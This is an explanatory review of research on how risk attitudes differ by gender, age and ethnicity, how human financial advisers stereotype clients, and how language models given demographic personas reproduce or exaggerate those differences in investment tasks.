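The evidence on ethnicity is thinner, and much of it comes from the United States. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about two-thirds of White families owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, compared with about two in five Black families and less than three in ten Hispanic families. Wealth differed even more. The median White family had about $285,000, roughly six times as much as the median Black family and more than four times as much as the median Hispanic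 family.

The same survey has asked people how much financial risk they are willing to take when they save or invest. In a 2005 article, Rui Yao, Michael Gutter and Sherman Hanna analysed the answers from 1983 to 2001. With income and other characteristics held constant, Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely than White respondents to accept any risk, but more likely to accept substantial risk. Calling one group "more risk averse" can't describe that pattern.

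Researchers can't control for discrimination as they can for income. Discrimination in hiring, housing and lending has reduced some families' income and wealth, so controlling for income and wealth removes part of its effect. Other effects remain, such as costlier credit or a well-founded distrust of financial firms. Any ethnic gap in risk-taking that remains after the usual controls could therefore still be a response to circumstances.

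The German panel recorded citizenship, not ethnicity. With full controls, Germans and foreign nationals gave similar ratings for risk in general. The difference for financial risk was also not statistically significant, but the data can't rule out a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Research on the "white male effect" is about how dangerous people think various hazards are. In a US survey that Melissa Finucane and colleagues published in 2000, White men rated a range of hazards as less risky than other groups did. Earlier work by James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz had traced most of the difference to about 30% of White men, who rated risks as extremely low. Finucane and colleagues found a more complicated pattern and suggested that trust and political outlook might help explain it. These results are not evidence that White men like risk more, because two people with the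 same risk attitude will act differently if one of them expects a worse outcome. The hazards were also mostly threats to health and safety, so the findings have limited relevance to investment advice.

### Why portfolios don't reveal risk attitudes

Share ownership shows what people do with their own money, but it doesn't depend only on their willingness to take risks. It also depends on how much money they have, how secure their income is and whether their employer offers a retirement plan.

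Suppose two people with the same risk attitude each keep $15,000 for emergencies and put the rest of their savings into stocks. The one with $100,000 in savings has 85% in stocks, and the one with $20,000 has 25%. If the wealthier person moves to a less secure job and doubles the emergency fund, the percentage in stocks falls to 70% with no change in risk attitude.

Age has a similar effect. In a standard model of lifetime investing, the best equity share is *a*(1 + *H*/*W*), where *W* is savings, *H* is the present value of secure future earnings and *a* is the share the person would choose with no future earnings. Risk attitude affects only *a*. If *a* is 20%, a young worker with $50,000 saved and future earnings worth $150,000 should hold 80% in shares, while an older worker with $200,000 saved and future earnings worth $50,000 should hold 25%. Insecure earnings count for less in *H*,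 so they lower the share. The model leaves out emergencies, and taken alone it implies that people with small savings and steady wages should hold more in shares, the opposite of the first example. Holdings are therefore hard to interpret even with good data on income.

With Dohmen and colleagues' German data, researchers can separate the effect of stated risk attitude on share ownership from other influences. About 34% of the households in the analysis owned shares. Women's lower willingness to take financial risks accounted for a difference of about four percentage points in ownership. Households headed by women were a further 8.3 points less likely to own shares than households headed by men with the same stated attitude, wealth and income. Some of the 8.3 points may still reflect attitude, because one survey question measures it imperfectly. Even so, anyone who inferred women's attitudes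 from their portfolios would probably overestimate their caution.

### Which differences have the best evidence

The table ranks the groups by how consistently different methods find a gap in the same direction. The age gap is larger than the gender gap but ranks second, because behavioural tasks show the age gap less consistently.

| Groups compared | Gap in surveys (standard deviations) | Main reason for doubt |
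|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.17 to 0.40 | The size depends on the task and the controls |
| Adults 40 years apart in age | About 0.3 to 0.6 | Few behavioural tasks show it, and ageing is hard to separate from birth cohort |
| World regions | Up to about 0.45 | Different surveys rank countries differently |
| US ethnic groups | No single reliable figure | The direction changes with the question, and holdings reflect wealth |

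A model that rates women or older people as more cautious is right about the direction of the average difference, and researchers can check whether the size is plausible. Research has not established a difference in risk tolerance between Black and White people with the same finances, so there is no known human difference to support a model's lower rating for a Black client.

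## What people and human advisers assume about others' risk attitudes

People expect women to be more cautious than men, and they tend to overestimate the difference when researchers ask them to guess its size.

### Guessing other people's gambles

In *Sex Differences and Statistical Stereotyping in Attitudes Toward Financial Risk* (Eckel and Grossman, 2002), participants each chose one of five gambles for real money. They then guessed which gamble every other participant had chosen, and earned money for each correct guess. Their guesses were much better than chance. Women chose more cautiously than men on average, but participants of both sexes overestimated how cautious the others were. They overestimated women's caution more than men's, so they guessed a wider gap between the sexes than there really was. Men's guesses about women were the furthest off.

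The payment rule may explain some of this. Suppose 40% of women choose gamble 2, 30% choose gamble 3 and 30% choose gamble 4, while 30% of men choose gamble 2, 30% choose gamble 3 and 40% choose gamble 4. The averages are 2.9 for women and 3.1 for men, a difference of only 0.2. But someone who knows these figures and wants as many correct guesses as possible should guess gamble 2 for every woman and gamble 4 for every man. Those guesses differ by two gambles, even though the guesser's beliefs are accurate.

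Daruvala (2006), in *Gender, Risk and Stereotypes*, found no significant difference between the risks that women and men took, yet participants of both sexes predicted that women would be more cautious. Their predictions combined this stereotype with their own attitude to risk. In the task closest to giving advice, participants made risky choices for other people, generally combining their own preference with their prediction for the group. A mistaken belief about women could therefore affect decisions made for individual women.

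In a 2002 study by Michael Siegrist, George Cvetkovich and Heinz Gutscher, people judged women as a group accurately but overestimated how much risk men took, so they exaggerated the gap between the sexes.

People have even been wrong about which nationality takes more risk. Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber reported in 1999 that people expected Chinese participants to take less risk than Americans, but the Chinese participants took more.

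Asking people to compare men and women directly may bring out a stereotype that has little effect when they judge one person at a time. In a 2025 experiment by Gangadharan and co-authors, participants valued companies about equally whether a man or a woman managed them. But when asked to compare male and female managers, most expected the men to take more risk.

### When the guesser knows something about the person

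A stereotype would do less harm if people dropped it once they had better information. Grossman and Lugovskyy (2011), in *An Experimental Test of the Persistence of Gender-Based Stereotypes*, tested whether people do this by varying what participants knew about the person whose gamble they had to predict. Some could only see the person, some had only the person's answers to two statements from a risk survey, and others had both. The researchers found that the stereotype still affected predictions when the survey answers were available.

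Grossman's follow-up, *Holding fast* (2013), varied the order of the information. One group of guessers saw the person first and then received the two answers, while the other group started with the answers. Each kind of information affected the predictions on its own, but when guessers had both, the stereotype outweighed the answers.

Giving gender some weight here may be reasonable. In a task with a gap of *d* = 0.55, gender accounts for about 7% of the variation in choices, slightly more than self-ratings explained in Dohmen and colleagues' lottery experiment. Two survey answers may predict a gamble no better than gender does, but they are still information about the individual, and a guesser who relies mainly on gender ignores some of that information.

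### Financial professionals

In *Stereotypes and false consensus*, Roth and Voskort (2014) asked financial professionals and students to predict how much risk other people would take, using demographic details and each person's self-rated willingness to take risks. The professionals, who have more practice at judging clients, were more accurate. Both groups stereotyped, and both overestimated how similar other people were to themselves, an error called false consensus. This error was strongest among the most experienced professionals.

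*Does good advice come cheap?* (Leuermann and Roth, 2012), which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, gives enough detail to compare the believed gap with a real one. The participants were 77 non-professionals (mostly students), 52 trainee advisers and 38 senior advisers with an average of 11 years' experience. Each predicted how much of a €100,000 lottery win eight real people had said they would invest. The winner could invest in steps of €20,000, and the money invested had an even chance of doubling or halving. Participants saw between zero and seven facts about each person and earned €0.50 for each correct prediction.

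Learning that the person was a man raised the predicted investment by €6,660, and learning that the person was a woman lowered it by €4,520, a difference of about €11,200. (The paper's text gives the difference as €4,520, but that is only the reduction for women.) When Germans born between 1976 and 1988 answered the same question in the household panel, the men invested €16,900 on average and the women €11,300. This gap of €5,600 is half the predicted difference.

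The comparison is rough. If participants overestimated how much everyone invests, the gap in euros would grow even if they had the proportions right. The four men in the experiment had also invested €15,000 more on average than the four women. However, four of each is far too few to represent the sexes, and the participants didn't know the actual amounts.

Leuermann and Roth measured accuracy by comparing each prediction with the average answer of panel members who shared the characteristics the participant could see. Knowing the person's own risk rating improved accuracy far more than any other fact did, while knowing the person's gender did not improve it significantly.

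Senior advisers valued the client's own risk rating less than trainees or non-professionals did. *Stereotypes and Risk Attitudes* (Leuermann and Roth, 2012), a companion paper on the same 167 people, asked participants to rank the facts they wanted to see. The client's own rating came first for 64% of the non-professionals and 58% of the trainees, but only 32% of the senior advisers. German rules already required advisers to ask clients about their attitude to risk, so the senior advisers had the most experience of using the answer. They may have trusted it less because they had met many clients who rated themselves inaccurately. Still, the rating was the most useful fact in this experiment, and the trainees predicted more accurately than the senior advisers.

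Clients' portfolios also tend to reflect their advisers' own tastes. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, surveyed 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe. Where an adviser's own equity share was one standard deviation higher, the clients' was about 0.3 standard deviations higher. When all the advisers considered the same ten fictional clients, those who held more in shares themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. Clients may choose advisers who think as they do, which could explain the first result but not the second.

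More than three-quarters of these advisers were men. A male adviser who likes risk may therefore assume both that a female client is like him and that she fits his idea of women, two errors that partly cancel out.

### Undercover clients in Hong Kong

Laboratory predictions leave out the adviser's commission. In 2018 and 2019, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent trained men and women to all 65 local firms in Hong Kong that advised ordinary investors (*Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, 2024). They used 32 actors, half of them women, according to MDRT's *The gender divide*.

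The actors said they wanted to invest for retirement and asked for specific products. Each played a client with high or low risk tolerance, high or low confidence, and an interest in local or international investments. The researchers assigned roles and firms at random, so female and male actors played the same range of clients. After each visit the actor recorded the recommendations in an online questionnaire.

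Because no one can say exactly which portfolio suits a given client, Bhattacharya and colleagues looked for advice that would suit no client. They counted a recommendation as poor if it consisted only of individual risky securities, or only of local ones. Both expose the client to risks that diversification would remove without lowering expected return. Even a client who wants a lot of risk can get it from a diversified portfolio and be compensated with a higher expected return.

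By this standard, much of the advice was poor for everyone. Advisers recommended only individual risky securities in 38% of visits. The rate was 41% at securities firms, which earn most of their money from trading commissions, and women and men fared alike there. It was 25% at financial planning firms, which sell a wider range of products, but women fared worse than men there. Fox Business' *Women get worse money advice from financial advisors than men* gives rates of 37% for women and 14% for men, presumably at the planning firms, since the two figures average about 25%.

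The women most likely to receive poor advice were those who presented themselves as confident, risk-tolerant or interested in local investments. Planners advised many of them to take undiversified risk. A simple stereotype of women as cautious does not explain this, because an adviser who applied it and ignored what these women said would have recommended something safer.

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the pattern to advisers' beliefs about clients' financial knowledge. Selling several products earns more commission than selling one diversified fund, but a knowledgeable client will notice and leave. An adviser who thinks women know less than men will expect fewer of them to notice, especially if the recommendation seems to match what the client asked for. The planning firms attract clients who know little about finance, and the researchers assume that the knowledge gap between women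 and men is larger among these clients than among securities firms' customers.

The researchers doubt that advisers simply dislike bold women, because such dislike should have produced a gap at both kinds of firm. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the two kinds of firm may employ different sorts of people.

The clients' stated preferences were scripted, so nearly all of the difference can be attributed to the advisers. One weakness is that the actors knew their own sex, and women and men may have delivered the loosely scripted conversation differently. The study also covers only first meetings, so it can't show what advisers would have recommended once they knew a client better.

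### Real clients at a German bank

In *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (2025), Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues used the records of about 27,000 real meetings at a large German bank. Since 2010, German law has required advisers to write minutes that include each recommendation and the reason for it. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues' 2021 working paper puts the sample at 13,239 clients and 4,604 advisers, with meetings from 2010 to 2017.

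Bucher-Koenen and colleagues' 2020 slides report that advisers recommended less risky products to women than to men, even after the researchers accounted for clients' risk preferences. According to their 2020 draft, the funds that advisers recommended to women also cost more on average than those in the same risk category that they recommended to men. Advisers were more likely to steer women towards the bank's own expensive mixed funds and less likely to give them a rebate on the purchase fee. The 2021 paper estimates that €10,000 invested in the most frequently recommended of these funds would be worth about €1,455 less after ten years than the same sum in a combination of share and bond funds with average costs.

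The adviser's influence is harder to separate from the client's preferences here than in Hong Kong, because real women and men ask for different things. In a survey of the bank's clients, more women than men said it was a relief to hand over financial decisions, while men more often wanted a second opinion. A mixed fund needs little attention, so some women may have been getting what they wanted.

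Several findings suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Women did not seek out the bank's own mixed funds more than men did, and advisers could have recommended much cheaper mixed funds. Women who scored higher on a test of financial knowledge rejected recommendations more often, while knowledge made no difference among men. We would expect this pattern if advisers gave women worse offers because they assumed women wouldn't notice. The differences also came mainly from male advisers, and Bucher-Koenen and colleagues report that female advisers discriminated less.

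The evidence on rebates points to both adviser and client, without a reliable figure for how much each contributed. The 2021 paper describes the rebates as hard to explain by clients' preferences, because it compares people buying the same fund. But the 2025 version reports that women were less sensitive to price, and customers who care about price may be more likely to ask for a discount. Choukhmane and colleagues draw a parallel with GPT-5.2, whose advice also differed both because women and men wrote different messages and because the model responded to the gender label.

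Other studies of advisers have found mixed results on whether women get safer portfolios. In an earlier undercover study by Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar, advisers encouraged women to hold more liquid assets than men. But among wealthy British investors, women with female advisers held less cash than men with female advisers. Human advisers' behavior is therefore a poor standard for judging a model unless the comparison specifies which advisers and how they are paid.

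### How a small difference becomes a large one

Bucher-Koenen and colleagues mention a theory that could explain why people judge others by their group. Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2016 that when people think about a group, they give too much weight to the types of people who are more common in it than in a comparison group. These types come to mind easily, even if most of the group's members don't fit them.

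In Crosetto and Filippin's experiment with the Eckel-Grossman lottery choice, for example, 20.5% of women and about 6% of men took the certain €4. Most women did not take it, but women were over three times as likely as men to do so. According to the theory, observers therefore associate taking the certain amount with women.

Suppose the observer gives people who take the certain sum twice their proper weight when thinking about women, and half when thinking about men. The observer will then believe that about 34% of women and 3% of men take it, a gap of 31 percentage points, which is about twice the real one. The weights are invented for illustration, but the direction of the error follows from the theory. The theory also implies that the error depends on which groups are compared. Someone will think of cautious women when comparing women with men, but may think of bold women when comparing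 young women with old women.

This differs from what economists call statistical discrimination, in which an adviser attributes the group's average to each member. An adviser can do that even with an accurate average. In Hong Kong, for instance, men scored higher than women on a test of financial knowledge in 2018, so the advisers there may have been right about the average and still have treated many women unfairly. The field studies are good evidence that advisers judge by group, but much weaker evidence that they exaggerate the difference between groups.

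The laboratory evidence on exaggeration fits the theory fairly well. Eckel and Grossman's participants overestimated a real gap. Daruvala's predicted a gap that didn't exist among the people in the room, but they may have been relying on a difference they had seen elsewhere. The theory explains how people exaggerate a real difference, but it can't by itself explain why Hsee and Weber's participants reversed one.

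### From beliefs to the text that models learn from

Language models learn from text written by people. If those people believe that women are much more cautious than men, their writing probably reflects that belief, and a model may learn it.

The overstated claims that Nelson criticised are evidence that some economics writing exaggerates sex differences in risk-taking. According to Nelson's *The power of stereotyping and confirmation bias to overwhelm accurate assessment* (2014), the belief in large differences has also spread into public debate about the stability of financial markets, success in business and environmental policy. The IZA World of Labor review concludes that the belief is stronger than the evidence for it. But academic papers are a small part of the text that AI models are trained on, and forums, novels and personal finance columns may not exaggerate by the same amount.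 Some of the training text is also accurate, including survey tables and Nelson's criticism.

It is an inference that models give exaggerated answers about risk because the text they were trained on is exaggerated. Baeckström and Matkovskyy write that models inherit stereotypes from their training data, and cite earlier findings of gender, racial and religious bias in GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Their experiment compares the recommendations of models and advisers but does not trace any recommendation back to the training text.

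A direct test would compare the answers of two otherwise identical models, one trained on text from which researchers had removed or corrected claims about gender and risk. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether a model with a large gender gap in its answers has repeated an exaggeration in the text or enlarged a difference that the text described correctly. After this training on text, developers also train models further, partly on people's ratings of their answers, which could weaken a stereotype, strengthen it or push the model too far the other way.

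## Experiments that give a model a demographic persona

A model can show a very large gap between women and men in an attribution task and none in a role-play task, even with the same descriptions of people.

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave 400 personas to two small, freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B, and tested them on three tasks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the personas, which are about 125 words each. Half are women and half men, spread evenly over four age bands between 20 and 60. One is Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert, practises calligraphy and is interested in day trading.

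### Judging a persona's attitude

In the attribution task, the models had to classify each persona's attitude as an investor.

| Label | Llama, women | Llama, men | OLMo, women | OLMo, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-loving | 4.0% | 44.0% | 4.5% | 66.0% |
| Risk-neutral | 1.5% | 31.5% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Risk-averse | 94.5% | 24.5% | 90.0% | 16.0% |

These percentages can be converted to a standardised difference, *d*, by assuming that each persona has a position on a hidden scale of caution, that women's and men's positions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the model labels personas "risk-averse" above the same cut-off for both sexes.

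For Llama, 94.5% of women lie above the cut-off, which puts it 1.60 standard deviations below the women's average. Only 24.5% of men lie above it, which puts it 0.69 standard deviations above the men's average. The two averages are therefore 1.60 + 0.69 = 2.29 standard deviations apart. The same calculation for OLMo gives 1.28 + 0.99, or about 2.28. With 200 personas of each sex, the sampling error in each gap is about a third of a standard deviation either way.

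Among people, the gap in caution between women and men is *d* = 0.17 to 0.40 in large surveys and about 0.55 in the lottery tasks that show the biggest difference. With a gap of *d* = 2.3, a randomly chosen woman would be more cautious than a randomly chosen man about 95% of the time, compared with 61% in the German household survey. If the gap had been 0.40 and Llama had still called 24.5% of men risk averse, it would have called about 39% of women risk averse.

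The assumptions fit only roughly. Both boundaries should give the same *d* for a given model, but using the one between "risk-loving" and the other two labels instead gives 1.6 for Llama and 2.1 for OLMo. Even 1.6 is nearly three times the largest human figure.

A gap of 2.3 in the labels doesn't prove that the models overestimate the difference between the average woman and the average man. The standard deviation in this calculation is the spread between personas, which may be much smaller than the spread between people. Suppose the real gap is 0.40 and the other details in a sketch account for 3% of the variation in risk attitude among people of the same sex. A perfectly informed judge's best guesses would then have a standard deviation of √0.03, or 0.17, within each sex. The gap in those guesses would be 0.40 divided by 0.17, also about 2.3.

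The models could therefore produce extreme labels even if their estimates of the averages were reasonable. Liu and colleagues set them to give their most probable answer every time, so if a model rated a woman as only slightly more likely to be risk averse than anything else, it would always give her that label. Eckel and Grossman's participants also had a reason to make extreme guesses, because they earned money for each correct one. But the labels would still mislead anyone who used them, since a program that sorted clients this way would treat nearly all women as cautious investors.

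The models also gave gender far more weight than age, whereas age makes the bigger difference in surveys of people. Llama labeled 54% of personas in their twenties and 72% of those in their fifties risk averse, which converts to a *d* of 0.48, compared with 0.41 for OLMo. Each age group includes both sexes, so the large gender gap widens the spread within each group and lowers *d*. Adjusting for this raises the age gap to about 0.8, around a third of the gender gap.

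### Choosing as the persona

Liu and colleagues next told the models to pretend to be each persona and split $10 between a fund tracking the S&P 500 (a US share index) and a ten-year US Treasury note. The prompt gave the historical average and standard deviation of monthly returns for both.

Llama put an average of $6.33 in shares when given a male persona and $5.11 when given a female one, a gap of 12% of the money available. That is close to the 10–15% gap usually found between men and women who play the Investment Game. OLMo showed a smaller gap, investing $7.13 with a male persona and $6.50 with a female one.

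The resemblance may be partly coincidence, because a month in an index fund is much less risky than a gamble that loses the whole stake half the time. The researchers also give averages without standard deviations, so *d* can't be calculated. The gap changed with the returns in the prompt. OLMo's gap rose from 6% of the money to 15% when the returns came only from recessions. In this experiment, age affected Llama's choices more than gender did, with personas in their twenties investing $6.51 and those in their fifties $4.31.

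In the third task, the models chose between gambles and certain sums. One gamble paid $200 with a 30% chance and $100 otherwise, for an average of $130. The model accepted or rejected each of seven certain sums, from $200 down to $100. The point where it switched from accepting to rejecting gives its certainty equivalent, the certain sum it values the same as the gamble.

Liu and colleagues fitted these answers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. A gain of *x* has the value *x*^α, and a loss of the same size has the value −λ*x*^β. If α is below 1, extra money adds less and less value, which makes a person cautious about gains. An α above 1 makes gambling for gains more attractive. If λ is above 1, losses weigh more heavily than gains. (The full model also allows for people misjudging probabilities.)

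The models' α values were almost identical for male and female personas. Llama's was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women, and OLMo's was 1.005 for both. The other values did not differ significantly by gender or age either.

| Task | Llama's gender gap | OLMo's gender gap | Closest human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a persona's risk attitude | *d* of about 2.3 | *d* of about 2.3 | *d* of 0.17 to 0.40 in surveys |
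| Split $10 between shares and a Treasury note | 12% of the money | 6% of the money | Usually 10–15% in the Investment Game |
| Choose between a gamble and certain sums | None | None | *d* of about 0.35 in three studies, none in two others |

Llama's gap was larger than the human gap, about the same size or absent, depending on the task. A study that used only one of the three tasks could have reached any of these conclusions.

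Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap vanished because the models can't apply demographic details to complex decisions. Their later tests support this, because the untrained models also failed to distinguish personas with explicitly stated risk attitudes, such as an entrepreneur who skydives and buys cryptocurrency and an accountant who avoids risk in any decision. Llama's average α was 1.208 for personas like the entrepreneur and 1.220 for those like the accountant, although the entrepreneur group should have scored higher. A task that doesn't separate these two groups can't show whether the model stereotypes women. The prompt may also have encouraged calculation, because it stated the gamble's average value and required answers that "follow economic logic".

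Another weakness is that the personas are not matched pairs that differ only in gender, so Qwen may have given men and women different jobs and hobbies. If it wrote more male day traders and more female teachers, Llama and OLMo could have been responding to the occupations. The measured gap would then combine Qwen's stereotypes with those of the model under test. Repeating the experiment while changing only Hassan's name and pronouns would separate the two.

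### Training a model to match a persona

Liu and colleagues saw the absence of a gap in the third task as a fault and tried to correct it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other.

The researchers first had the model label each of the 400 personas as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse, using the question from the attribution task. They then paired each persona with two statements from an existing collection, a preferred one that matched the label and a rejected one that did not. For a persona labelled risk-seeking, the preferred statement might be "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles."

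DPO then adjusts the model to make the preferred statement more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(β[log(*r*₊) − log(*r*₋)])

where *r*₊ is the probability that the model now gives the preferred statement divided by its original probability, and *r*₋ is the same ratio for the rejected statement. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β here is a setting that controls the strength of the adjustment (it is unrelated to the β in prospect theory). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred statement's probability while halving the other's, the loss falls to about 0.626.

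This process doesn't use anyone's actual risk attitude. Applied to Llama's own labels, it would attach cautious statements to 189 of the 200 women and 49 of the 200 men. Liu and colleagues justify the labels by saying they agree with earlier research. They do agree on the direction of the gap, but the labels differ far more between the sexes than people's risk attitudes do. The training could therefore teach the model to apply the stereotype in tasks where it previously had no effect.

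The evaluation could not have shown whether training widened the gender gap, because it used new personas, such as the entrepreneur and the accountant, whose descriptions state their attitude to gains and losses. Testing for a wider gap would require personas that differ in gender and don't mention risk. For personas who seek risk in both gains and losses, training moved Llama's λ from 0.42 to 0.16, in the intended direction, but α rose only from 1.208 to 1.213. In the version published at the EMNLP conference, Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that DPO can improve the values that describe losses. These results suggest that the trained model is better at following a description that mentions risk.

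Labels from real people would be a safer training target. If a survey had recorded each person's own risk rating, the cautious statements would go to the people who described themselves as cautious, and the training data would preserve the overlap between women's and men's risk ratings.

### Ten models on the Holt-Laury task

A one-line persona avoids the problem of personas having different jobs and hobbies. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told ten models that they were a man or a woman and had them complete the Holt-Laury task 35 times in each role.

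Google's Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner made more cautious choices when given a female persona than a male one. xAI's Grok-3 may have done the reverse. Meta's Llama models varied, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did not change their choices with the persona's gender. The GPT models mostly chose as a risk-neutral person would.

A faithful simulation would show very little difference here, because the gap between women and men in Filippin and Crosetto's pooled data was only about a third of one safe choice. If a model's answers varied as much as people's do, with 35 answers per role, the gap would have to be about 0.9 of a choice, nearly three times the human gap, to be distinguishable from chance. Models often vary less than that, which makes smaller gaps detectable but also inflates *d*. The variation among 35 answers to one prompt comes from randomness in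 the model's output, not from differences in attitude like those among 35 people.

Mazyaki and colleagues treat a gender gap as a sign of quality, praising DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite for reproducing human behaviour, especially on gender, and counting other models' insensitivity as a shortcoming. But they used the Holt-Laury task, on which people show one of the smallest gender gaps, and compared the models' gaps with general findings that women are more cautious. On this task, a model with no gap is closer to the human gap of 0.17 than a model with a gap of 0.4. The paper presents the gaps as distances on a chart, without standardised differences, so it doesn't establish which models exaggerate the human gap.

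The same experiment tested whether models follow an explicit instruction about risk, which matters more for personal advice. The researchers compared the choices each model made when told to be highly cautious with those it made when told to be adventurous. Most models changed their choices substantially. One of the two exceptions, DeepSeek-chat, took more risk when told to be cautious.

The other exception was the smaller Llama model, whose choices hardly changed with the persona. They stayed close to the average of Holt and Laury's human participants throughout, and the researchers ranked Meta's models highest for similarity to people. A model can therefore score well on similarity by matching the average person, even if its choices don't reflect the individual described in the prompt.

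### Personas taken from real people

Several researchers have built personas from survey respondents, so that they could compare each model's answers with those of the people it was imitating.

The largest of these experiments is *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, which repeated the Global Preferences Survey with eight models. The researchers wrote a persona in the local language for each of about 70,000 real respondents in 74 countries, using the respondent's location and demographic details. The models predicted individual answers modestly well and reproduced many of the differences by gender and age. In all eight models, female personas were less willing than male personas to take risks, as in the real survey. The models did much worse on differences between cultures and countries, and their predictions were better for richer countries.

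The test of gender differences checked whether the model's gap had the right direction and was statistically distinguishable from zero. With tens of thousands of personas, a gap several times too large would pass as easily as an accurate one. The result is good evidence that these models' answers correctly reflect which gender is more cautious on average, but it doesn't rule out that they exaggerate the difference.

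Correlations have the same limitation. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025) asked 1,272 Americans to rate shares, bonds and cash from 1 to 5. They asked GPT-4 the same questions in 1,200 runs, each with a stated gender, age group and income group. They then compared the average ratings of the three investments in eight demographic groups, and the 24 averages for people had a correlation of 0.73 with the 24 for the model. In both sets, men rated shares higher than women did.

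Fedyk and colleagues conclude that adding demographic details removes the model's bias. But the correlation between the model's averages and people's would be a perfect 1 even if every difference between averages were three times as large in the model as in people. It can also be high just because the model matches people's general preferences among investments, even if it gets the differences between groups wrong.

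The researchers also ran GPT-4 without a persona 150 times. Its ratings resembled those of young people with high incomes in 83% of runs, although that group made up less than 30% of the population. After they gave the model invented examples with the groups' ratings reversed, its default ratings reversed too. They infer that GPT-4 was adopting the identity of a young high earner rather than favouring shares for their own sake. If so, answers given without a demographic label aren't neutral and may suit one group better than others.

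Lim's *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk-Averse?* used more detailed personas, based on respondents to household surveys in the United States, Australia and Germany. The US version gave GPT-4o-mini a person's age, sex, marital status, income, education, work, health and score on three questions about finance. The model then answered the survey's question about financial risk ten times as that person. Overall, its answers leaned towards taking risks, but were more cautious for women, older people, the unemployed and people with less money or education.

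On a four-point scale, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer as the real person only 41% of the time, so even a detailed description leaves much of a person's risk attitude unexplained. The model's answers also varied less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.72 versus 0.77. That difference alone would make *d* about 7% larger for the same gap between women and men.

Location can produce bigger errors. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song et al., 2025) compared models' predictions with the lottery choices of real people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Nanjing and Dhaka. It summarised the choices with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for a risk-neutral person and rises with caution. The table gives the estimates for three of the cities.

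| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

A gamble with even odds of paying $100 or $20 is worth $60 on average. Someone with the risk-aversion coefficient of real Sydney residents would value it the same as a guaranteed payment of about $54, while GPT-4o's simulated resident would value it the same as about $40.

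GPT-4o overestimated caution in all four cities, including Dhaka, but the size of its error varied. An error of the same size everywhere would not be a stereotype, because it would preserve the differences between groups. GPT-4o exaggerated the gap between Sydney and Nanjing, which was 0.29 in people and 1.03 in the model, and understated the gap between Hong Kong and Sydney, which was 0.35 in people and 0.23 in the model. OpenAI's o1-mini was closer to the real figures but reversed the order of Hong Kong and Sydney.

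### A gambling persona with a built-in goal

Some persona prompts include an instruction that could explain the result without any stereotype. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The model could bet or stop in each round, for up to 50 rounds. There were three kinds of machine, and each persona played 150 sessions.

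The rich persona played 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. The model also rated each round's risk from 0 to 100, and the poor and rich personas' ratings differed by *d* = 4.15. Dubedy attributes the pattern to prospect theory, in which people who feel they are losing gamble to recover.

But the personas also had different goals. The prompt told the rich player, who had $10,000, to "avoid unnecessary risk", and the poor player, who had $50, to "take calculated risks" to improve their finances. A rich player who stops after one round on a machine that doesn't favour the player is following the prompt. Dubedy acknowledges that the goals differ, but argues that they don't dictate details such as how long to play. Even so, because wealth and goal changed together, the experiment can't show what wealth alone did. Testing each persona with each goal would have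 separated the two effects.

In Lim's experiment, GPT-4o-mini made poorer personas more cautious, the reverse of Dubedy's result. In Fedyk and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 rated shares higher when playing people with high incomes, as the real high earners did. Dubedy's instructions are the most obvious explanation for the reversal, but the models and tasks also differ, so these comparisons don't prove it. The *d* of 4.15 can't be compared with human figures, because the calculation treats thousands of rounds from the same three personas as separate observations.

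### How models choose without a persona

In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested were risk-neutral by default, meaning that they valued a gamble at its average payoff. In their comparison of GPT-4o with the people in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, the typical person valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36, while GPT-4o valued it at $50. People valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, while GPT-4o valued it at $5.

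The same pattern appears in much newer models. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured the default risk attitudes of 54 models and 547 people with survey questions, lotteries and real people's everyday dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. The researchers kept the 29 models that were capable and consistent enough to give meaningful results. On average, these models were slightly more risk averse than people, and they differed less from one another than people did.

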